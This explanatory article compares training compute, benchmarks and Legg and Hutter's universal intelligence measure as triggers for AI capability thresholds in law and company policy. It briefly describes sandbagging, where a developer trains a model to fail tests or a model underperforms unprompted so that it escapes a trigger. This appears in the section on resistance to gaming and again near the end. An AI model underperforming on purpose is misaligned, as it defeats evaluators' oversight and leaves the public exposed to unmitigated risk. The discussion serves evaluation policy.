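# Universal intelligence measures, training compute and benchmarks as triggers for AI capability thresholds

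## What a capability threshold is and what can trigger it

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a law or company policy requires a model's developer to take steps such as further testing or stronger safeguards. Rule-makers are mostly concerned with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Nobody can observe an ability directly, so a rule also needs a trigger, which is a measured quantity with a cut-off for deciding in practice whether a model has reached the threshold. The quantity might be the amount of computation used to train the model or its score on a set of tests.

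Many large AI developers have published policies of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveys twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* ("frontier" here means the most capable models of the day). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). In law, the leading example is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Company policies mostly tie safeguards to capability, while regulators have mostly used the computation spent on training as a proxy for it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

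### From a feared harm to a duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. This rule is the middle of a longer process, which starts with a harm that somebody wants to prevent and a capability that would make the harm more likely. A measure then stands in for the capability, a cut-off divides the measure's values, somebody decides which side a given model falls on, and a duty follows.

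OpenAI's April 2025 policy on cyberattacks aims to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the line much lower, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage.) A model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, objects that OpenAI never explicitly links its capability levels to its definition of severe harm. Readers therefore cannot tell how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a model reaches "High".

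Someone must then choose a way to measure the capability. Testers can't let a model attack real companies, so they use a substitute, such as a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues consider this simulation the best public proxy for the capability, but not a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed. The cut-off might be a certain number of completed steps. OpenAI's wording includes no such number, and people could disagree about what "reasonably hardened" means. Companies often use unpublished internal tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard for outsiders to check their decisions.

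The last two links are the decision that a model has met the threshold and the duty to act on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "if-then commitment", in which the developer takes a stated action if a model reaches a stated level. Amazon's policy, for example, rules out public deployment of a model that meets its thresholds unless appropriate mitigations are in place. Deciding that a model has met the threshold is a separate step from running the test, but under a voluntary policy the company that wants to release the model usually does both.

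These choices depend on one another. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) present them to policymakers as five linked questions, from which risks to counter to which requirements to impose. They also say that, other things equal, stricter requirements should have a higher cut-off. A number that works well for a reporting duty may therefore be too low for a ban on release.

### Three families of measure

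Theorists have tried to define intelligence mathematically for any agent. The best-known attempt is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, which measures an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. It could appeal to rule-makers because it does not depend on anyone's choice of test questions. No law or company policy found so far uses a formal measure of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues sort the natural candidates for AI thresholds into properties of the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of a model, the model itself (such as its test results) and its impact (such as its number of users). They do not propose a formal measure of intelligence in any of these categories.

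Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip, can perform 312 trillion of these a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed, in Heim and Koessler's example. The EU's trigger is 10^25 FLOP, roughly what a thousand such chips could perform in a year at full speed. *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The argument for using compute as a trigger is that models trained with more of it make smaller prediction errors, an observed regularity described by scaling laws, and also tend, less reliably, to be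 more capable.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can take the same test. A model's score applies only to the conditions under which it was tested. These include the test setup, meaning the software, tools and instructions through which the model takes the test, and elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what the model can do, through better prompts, more computing time or additional training. A model that fails with a bare prompt may pass with a search tool and ten attempts. When the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

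xAI, the developer of the Grok models, put benchmark triggers into its policy in 2025. It would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate stayed below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. For biological and chemical risks the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records. (xAI (2026) has since published a newer framework, dated June 30.) Both figures concern how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. For ability, METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for smaller developers, provides a closer example: a developer may rely on low-cost checks while its model scores below every figure on a list of general benchmarks, since such a model is behind the frontier.

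### Whom a rule covers, and when protections must begin

Triggers serve two purposes. A scope trigger determines which developers or models a rule covers, and a safeguard trigger determines when a developer must add protections, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters on what the model will answer.

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is a scope trigger, and it can be crude because the law provides ways to correct it. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* allows the provider to argue, with the notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower and even rougher figure, 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language,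 images or video, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

Other fields use thresholds in the same way. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create. Supervisors use a bank's size to decide which banks to examine closely, not to judge whether a bank is about to fail.

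OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks is a safeguard trigger, where a rough measure does more damage because no finer test follows it. If the measure understates what the model can do, the company releases the model with too little protection. If it overstates this, the company restricts a tool that defenders could have used to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Training compute could not serve as this trigger, because a count of operations doesn't show whether the model is good at breaking into networks or at folding proteins, and so which protections it needs. Heim and Koessler's general rule is to attach light, provisional duties to crude proxies, and burdensome or final ones to measures that follow risk more closely. They want to use compute as an "initial filter" and then capability tests to determine the safeguards.

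The AI Act does not fully separate the two jobs. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP also triggers duties to mitigate systemic risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler argue that the codes of practice under the Act should vary those duties with the results of model evaluations, so that compute alone does not determine them.

### Three tests of a trigger

**Measurability** covers who can take the measurement, when they can take it, how much work it takes and how large the error is. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can get a benchmark score only once there is a model to test, and can count users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a rule can't reasonably require care over training data if the developer learns only after deployment that the rule applied. Calculating compute also takes little work, while capability tests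 require skilled labor. These tests mostly err by underestimating a model, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability that better elicitation may later reveal. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute.

The two works disagree about whether outsiders can check compute or capability more easily. Heim and Koessler hold that compute is easier to verify, since the firms that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses without learning any trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to rerun an evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's machines. Each view is right about a different stage, because only someone who can see into the data center can check anything during training, while anyone with access to the model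 can repeat a public benchmark after release. Neither kind of check helps if the developer alone decides whether a rule applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York to warn that hardly anyone may declare themselves covered under such an arrangement.

**Resistance to gaming** is how well a measure prevents a developer from easily changing the number without changing what it is supposed to represent. Companies usually want high benchmark scores for advertising. A trigger reverses this incentive because a low score avoids a duty. A developer can choose easy tests, put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, or train the model to do badly on the test questions while keeping the underlying skill. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and a model might also do it unprompted. Compute is harder to game in this way because, with a given design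 and training method, using less of it produces a weaker model.

**Correlation with danger** is where compute does worst. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the slippage accumulates, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A capability test skips the early steps but not the last one. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one type of attack as

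expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. A test of hacking skill bears most directly on P. How many people try depends also on who can get hold of the model, and the authors add a multiplier for this, set at 1 for a model available to the public through an online service. It falls below 1 if the developer restricts access to trusted customers, and it can rise above 1 if the developer publishes the model's files for anyone to copy and alter. The same model with the same score can thus be more or less dangerous depending on how the company releases it.

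Some benchmarks fail this test because they measure the wrong thing. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that MASK, the benchmark behind xAI's honesty cut-off, has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI causing disaster in pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The objection seems sound, because a model could be truthful in nearly every answer on such a test and still be dangerous. The cut-off also tolerates lies in up to half the cases, which is a lenient standard even for honesty.

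### Missed models and needless captures

Any cut-off on an imperfect measure will miss some dangerous models that fall below it and capture some harmless ones above it. Raising the cut-off captures fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both errors requires a better measure.

The two errors harm different people. Capturing a model needlessly costs the developer money, delays its work, and takes up a regulator's time. The developer notices at once and will complain. Missing a model that should have been captured costs the developer nothing at first. The public bears the harm, which may be irreversible, and may learn of the mistake only when the harm occurs. This helps explain why people differ over which error they would rather tolerate, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

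The right cut-off depends on how much harm comes from missing a dangerous model (M) and from capturing a harmless one (C). If the chance that a model is dangerous is p, capturing it is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p exceeds C / (C + M). If M is 99 times C, the rule should capture any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. When the duty is only to notify and test, C is small, and a low cut-off on a rough measure makes sense. C is larger when the duty is to withhold a useful model, so there is less reason to capture many models, and the rule needs a measure that can tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

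The number of models covered unnecessarily can still grow. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the chip time for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions and excluding staff, and that cost falls as chips improve. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to raising it, although it was based on 2023 technology. As of July 27, 2026, the Act still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that must oversee many models can give less attention to each, and small firms may abandon a product rather than go through the regulatory process.

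Even a low threshold does not catch every dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues warn that a system trained on particular kinds of data can have dangerous abilities in one field and still do poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest using several triggers, one for general capability and others for specific risks. Meeting any one of them would be enough for a system to be covered.

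## Universal intelligence: the formula and why it cannot be read off a model

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to measure the intelligence of people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on a single scale, without relying on hand-picked test questions. An IQ test could not provide that scale, because it ranks a person against other people and covers the abilities that matter for human intelligence.

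### From informal definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter looked for common features in ten existing definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists. The definitions tend to describe an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and adapts to situations that nobody could fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter used these features to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had already used this working definition in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005).

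Legg and Hutter express this mathematically by having the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward stands in for the goal, because a tester can't explain a goal in words to a dog or to most machines but can reward the right behavior. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player does best by always guessing one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

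The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. The agent can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons, since the definition doesn't restrict how the agent works inside. Each μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way. E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It includes games of chance, because a program can give each side of a coin a probability of one half even though it can't predict the toss.

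V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. An interaction that never ends could bring an infinite total, which would make the sum useless. Researchers usually prevent this by discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. To keep the score from depending on a choice of discount, Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V therefore lies between 0 and 1, and an environment where speed matters gives more reward for early success.

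K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine (an idealized general-purpose computer). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but a typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048.

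Simple environments weigh more partly because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments can't all have equal positive weights that add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. An agent that bets on simple patterns will be right more often, on average, if simple environments count for more.

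Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment with a rich and unpredictable structure would have high complexity, and therefore a low weight, even if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

### Deep Blue, a simple learner and AIXI

Legg and Hutter tried the definition on a few agents whose order seems obvious. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. It earns a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of past rewards and usually repeats the action that has earned the most scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Programs that remember more of the past or plan further ahead score higher still. Legg and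 Hutter could not place humans on the scale, but suspected that people might not do especially well, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts with the weights 2^(−K) as its probabilities for which environment it is in, and adjusts them after each observation. At every step it considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can score higher on the same reference machine, because the score is the quantity that AIXI maximizes. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats a policy as maximally intelligent exactly when it is optimal under these weights. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking built around AIXI, so the agreement between the measure and AIXI is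 not independent evidence for either. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations.

### Two agents and two reference machines

An invented example shows how the weights work. Consider only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with a complexity of 3 bits. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−3) = 0.125. Agent 1 earns an expected reward of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and agent 2 earns 0.4 in A and 0.9 in B. Agent 1 scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.2375, and agent 2 scores 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2125.

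Now take a second reference machine on which B has the shorter program, so that the two complexities change places.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A = 2 bits, B = 3 bits | Score if A = 3 bits, B = 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2375 | 0.1375 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2125 | 0.275 |

The agents behave as before, but agent 2 now has twice agent 1's score. A rule with a cut-off of 0.22 would cover only agent 1 on the first machine and only agent 2 on the second.

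### Why nobody can calculate the weights

The complexities were given in the toy case, but no general method can find them for real environments. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, including programs that keep running without any sign of whether they will ever finish. A short program that produces the environment therefore only sets an upper limit on K. If the best known program has 30 bits and somebody later finds one with 20, the environment's weight is at least 1,024 times the value calculated from the 30-bit program.

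Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition but do not think it refutes the definition. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity that would allow a shorter description, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If mathematicians had instead defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter conclude that theorists should keep the definition clean and improve the tests. Researchers have since built various approximations, including *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026). The comparison is a fair defense of the concept, but a regulator who took this advice would be using one of the approximate tests as the trigger, with whatever flaws it has.

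Even someone who could calculate K would still need to choose the reference machine. Kolmogorov complexity has a well-known protection against this choice, the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and W, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c for every object x

This holds because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs. The translator has a fixed length, so it adds the same number of bits however complicated x is. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be almost the same on any reasonable machine, because a few hundred bits hardly matter for a long novel.

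K is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a difference of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by up to 1,024, and a difference of 100 bits by up to about 10^30. The formula gives the highest weights to environments with short programs, for which a fixed number of bits makes the largest relative difference. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) remarks that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cutoff will vary with the machine. The theorem therefore does little to limit how much the choice of machine changes the weights of the environments that count most.

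### How far a chosen machine can move the score

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine could alter the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed how large it can be if nothing restricts the choice. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment μ and any margin ε above zero, however small, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score satisfies

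V(π, μ) / 2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ) / 2 + ε

To build it, Hibbard makes the one-bit program "1" produce the favored environment, which gives that environment a weight of one half. The program for any other environment must start with a long run of zeros, which pushes the combined weight of all the others below ε. If the favored environment is chess, an agent's universal intelligence score is half its chess score plus a negligible remainder. Deep Blue, Legg and Hutter's example of low general intelligence, would then score near the top.

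Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further, with Hutter now attacking a measure he had helped to create. They work with a slightly larger set of environments and use discounting, but the structure is the same. A choice of weights in their setting counts as universal if every environment has a weight above zero and the weights add up to no more than 1. They proved the following for any ε above zero:

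- Given any universal weights for the score, there are other universal weights such that an AIXI built with those others scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- Given any AIXI, there are universal weights on which it scores at most ε, although the best possible score on them is at least 1 − ε.
- Given any computable policy, there are universal weights on which it scores within ε of the best possible score. The policy of doing nothing is one example.

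To prove the second result, Leike and Hutter define an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. They give this environment a weight of 1 − ε and share the remaining ε among all environments. Averaged with these weights, AIXI's reward is close to zero, while the reward of any agent that starts with a different action is close to the maximum.

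The third result uses a "dogmatic prior", which puts half the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that uses these weights to guess which environment it is in has good reason never to depart, unless it already expects very little reward from staying. It therefore never finds out that departing might be harmless. This is also why AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. A sequence predictor sees the right answer each time and can correct a bad starting assumption, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

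For agents that consider only a fixed number of steps, Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose programs begin with a string that scrambles the agent's actions. Every scrambling string has equal weight, so no action is better than any other and every policy gets the same score. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a theory relative to the machine, though they allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

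These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that an ordinary choice would be bad. Accepting only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine looks like a weak way to exclude the bad ones, given the translator lengths Leike and Hutter calculated for their examples. Running the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes at most about 10 extra bits if ε is 0.001. The translator in the other direction is longer, but most of the length that depends on the dogma comes from describing the favored policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description. The remedy also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

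### Hibbard's and Goertzel's revisions

Hibbard objects to the weights as well as to the machine. Occam's razor is a principle for choosing between answers, so it favors short programs when an agent is trying to explain what it has seen. In an intelligence test, however, the programs are the questions, and longer programs tend to pose harder ones, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard concedes that the weights must eventually shrink toward zero if there are infinitely many environments, so he proposes using a finite number. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, though it welcomes the idea of measuring performance across many environments.

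In Hibbard's finite version, each environment is a machine with a limited number of internal states. A lower limit on size prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score, and an upper limit keeps the total number finite, which makes it possible to give larger environments more weight. However, Hibbard proved that if all environments of the same size have equal weight and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent receives the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Learning is useless in this case because the past carries no information about the future, so the measure needs some preference for predictable environments. Finally, Hibbard suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, within set limits on program length, because such programs would tend to resemble the physical world.

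The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also moved the measure closer to the world in which agents operate. His paper *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) separates goals from environments and lets the user choose a probability distribution for each. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is its expected success at goals drawn from one distribution in environments drawn from the other. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) restates the definition and adds that success should be judged over the time natural to each goal. A second version, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also divides by the computing effort spent, so if two agents are equally successful, the one that uses less computation scores higher.

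Legg and Hutter had already rejected efficiency as part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. For a safety rule, their position is stronger than Goertzel's, because a model that can plan a destructive attack doesn't become safe by using a lot of electricity, although the cost may limit how many people can afford to try. Goertzel's other change is more useful to a rule-maker because it makes the choice of goals and environments explicit, whereas the original formula leaves that choice implicit in the reference machine.

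### Natural machines and time limits

Defenders of the original measure mostly reply that sensible people would pick a sensible machine. Legg and Joel Veness tested this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by sampling random programs from a very simple machine. Agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. They found it encouraging that this was the first and only machine they had tried, but acknowledged that it was only one data point. The result makes it less likely that many simple machines give absurd rankings, but it does not establish that two reasonable machines would agree on close cases, which a cut-off requires.

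A mathematical definition of "natural" would be a better answer. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller looked for one by treating a machine as unnatural if it is hard for other machines to imitate. He considered universal machines imitating one another at random, and how often each would turn up in the long run. He proved that no stable long-run distribution exists over the set of all machines, and gave reasons to think that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail too. Restricting the set of machines can remove some of the dependence in some situations, but then someone has to choose the restriction.

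The other main repair replaces K with a complexity that takes running time into account. Legg and Hutter suggest Kt, a measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, for which Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, give the formula

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log of running time) among programs that produce x

With logarithms to base 2, a program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps has a score of 30. A program of 25 bits that finishes in 4 steps has a score of 27, so it counts as simpler. Once a tester has found a program with a score of 27, no program that runs for more than 2^27 steps can score lower, so the search ends. Time limits make complexity computable, though often only with a great deal of computation. The result still depends on the choice of machine, because program length and running time both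 do. Legg and Hutter note that Kt keeps its version of the invariance property only if the machines can simulate one another without slowing down by more than a constant factor.

### What a cut-off would mean

Theorists can use the measure without settling these matters. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as a hypothetical continuum on which human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI lie in that order, and argues that the boundaries therefore do not need very precise definitions. A law needs a precise boundary because developers have to know whether a duty applies to them. Legg does not use the formula to set such a boundary. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he proposed to recognize human-level general AI when people, after some effort, cannot find cognitive tasks on which the machine does worse than a human.

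A legislature that wanted a cut-off of, say, 0.6 would have to specify a reference machine in the law, because the number would mean nothing without one. Developers would have an interest in which machine it chose. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one environment has a weight of 0.999 and returns full reward or none depending on the agent's first action. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so a cut-off of 0.6 would separate agents only by their first action. With a more reasonable machine, a regulator could try to anchor the scale by testing people, but would still have to decide how to present the environments to them. The same problem arises with a language model, whose observations and rewards have to be put into text somehow. Its score would depend on the test setup, as benchmark scores do.

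A developer could also lower the score on purpose by training a model to fail in the simplest environments. Because simple environments carry most of the weight, the model would score poorly, but it could keep its abilities in complicated ones. Deep Blue had this profile too, though it wasn't designed to deceive testers.

The measure's main weakness as a trigger is its weak connection to harm. Suppose that on some ordinary machine the shortest program for a simulated attack on a company's network had only 50 bits, about six typed characters. The environment's weight would be 2^(−50), or about 9 × 10^(−16), and a model that went from complete failure to complete success at the attack would gain only that much from this environment. A realistic simulation would need a far longer program and weigh even less. The model's total score might still rise noticeably if the same training had made it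 better at learning in general, but that increase would reflect the general improvement, not the skill at breaking into networks.

A high score on a sensible reference machine would still be informative. Legg and Hutter argue that such an agent must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, and an agent that learns so quickly could probably learn to do dangerous things. A low score would offer little reassurance, because a system that could only design toxins would be dangerous but, like Deep Blue, would have almost no universal intelligence. Factual knowledge also adds little to the score, because the average runs over environments that mostly have nothing to do with our world. Knowing the literature on viruses would help a model in a real laboratory but hardly at all in an arbitrary computable game.

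A rule-maker could correct for this by choosing a reference machine on which simulated networks and laboratories have very short programs, so that they dominate the score. Hibbard's construction guarantees that such a machine exists for any environment. The score would then be close to an ordinary benchmark result for those simulations, and would again depend on someone's choice of tasks.

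## Tests built on the theory: sequence tests, simulated environments and ARC

Nobody can test an agent in every computable environment, so researchers who build tests from the theory can use only a small part of it. In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test (C for comprehension), which uses letter series, a familiar item in IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo developed it further in 2000, some years before Legg and Hutter published their formula.

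### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

Makers of IQ tests learn how hard a question is by giving it to people and counting the failures. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado wanted to calculate the difficulty from the question alone. For each series in their test, they searched the programs of a very small programming language for the simplest one that produced it. They defined the difficulty of the series as that program's Kt, Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits.

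Kt is useful here because it also estimates the work of finding the answer. Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more of the running time. It finds a program that is ℓ bits long and runs for τ steps after at most about 2^ℓ × τ total steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log τ, which is Kt. Each extra bit therefore doubles the search, so a 60-bit item takes up to about a thousand times as much searching as a 50-bit one. The complexity measured here is that of the solution, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula uses the complexity of the environment.

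A fair item also needs a single defensible answer. After a, b, b, c, c, the rule "write the nth letter n times" gives another c, but "one a, then every letter twice" gives d. The two rules are about equally long, so the C-test excludes this series. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), one explanation of the series must be significantly simpler than all the others. The paper also reports the criticism that the test is static, since the test-taker only reads a series and answers, without having to explore or act.

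Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, notes that fairly simple, specialized programs can do well on psychometric tests for people without being intelligent. A program that only looked for short rules in letter series could score highly on the C-test in the same way.

### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, makes the agent act. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* they avoid calculating any complexities by drawing programs at random. If a tester chooses the bits of a program by tossing a coin, a given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Short programs then appear about as often as the formula wants them to count, and the score is a plain average:

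AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ (total reward of agent π in sampled program i), for i = 1 to N

This differs slightly from universal intelligence, because every program that produces an environment adds to the environment's weight, while the original formula counts only the shortest one.

The programs are in BF, a language with eight one-character commands for moving along a tape, changing a number, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each round the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and an observation. To deal with programs that never finish, the testers discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a round, and about 90% stay within this limit. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, so an agent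 that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

Legg and Veness acknowledged that the choice of reference machine affects which environments the test favors. A machine like the programming language Lisp would favor environments made of lists, and one like Prolog would favor logical rules. If they used a complex machine, they would want it to resemble the real world, so that each challenge came up about as often as it does in life. Such a machine is much harder to build, so they started with BF. Hernández-Orallo objects in *Artificiality's First Exam* that simple, uninteresting environments dominate both this test and the measure it approximates.

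Researchers in Valencia gave a related set of interactive tests to human volunteers and to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Insa-Cabrera stated in advance that, in a good result, the difference in scores would match the real difference in intelligence. *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the humans and the algorithm scored similarly.

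Few people would call Q-learning, a textbook method from 1989, as intelligent as a human being, so the result counted against the test. Most of what people are good at, such as using language, recognizing objects and guessing what others will do, does not help in a small artificial world with arbitrary rules. A legislature that had set a cut-off at the average human score would have imposed duties on a very simple program. A measure of intelligence has to agree with the obvious cases before anyone can trust it on the others, though it is awkward to reject a measure for contradicting human judgment when it was designed to be independent of it. Insa Cabrera proposed matching the complexity of the environments better to the test-taker and adding social behavior.

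### C-test ONE: a language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo returned to the C-test in 2026 to deal with saturation. Benchmark designers usually rate questions by how well people or current models answer them, so they cannot rate a question that nobody has solved yet. The new version, C-test ONE, calculates difficulty in advance, as the original did, but replaces the small programming language with a language model. Programs are now descriptions in ordinary English or pseudocode, which the language model runs by following them.

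The length of a description p is the number of bits by which it surprises the reference model:

cost(p) = −log₂ (probability that the model gives to p after reading the terms shown)

A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. The difficulty of an item is then

Kt = the smallest value of (cost(p) + log₂ τ) among descriptions p from which the model produces the right continuation

where τ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes on the way, including its reasoning. Somebody still has to choose the reference machine, which was the main objection to universal intelligence, but the chosen machine now contains a great deal of human knowledge. "The kings and queens of England" is a short description for such a model, as it is for many people. A minimal computer would need the whole list.

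A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, composes each item from a theme, the number of facts to recall and the number of operations to apply to them. For the theme "months of the year", it wrote a rule that reverses each month's name, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's position, which gives yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5 and so on. To validate the item, the same model runs the rule from scratch without seeing its earlier answer. The item is valid if two of three runs agree, and a second set of three runs produces the same result, again with two in agreement.

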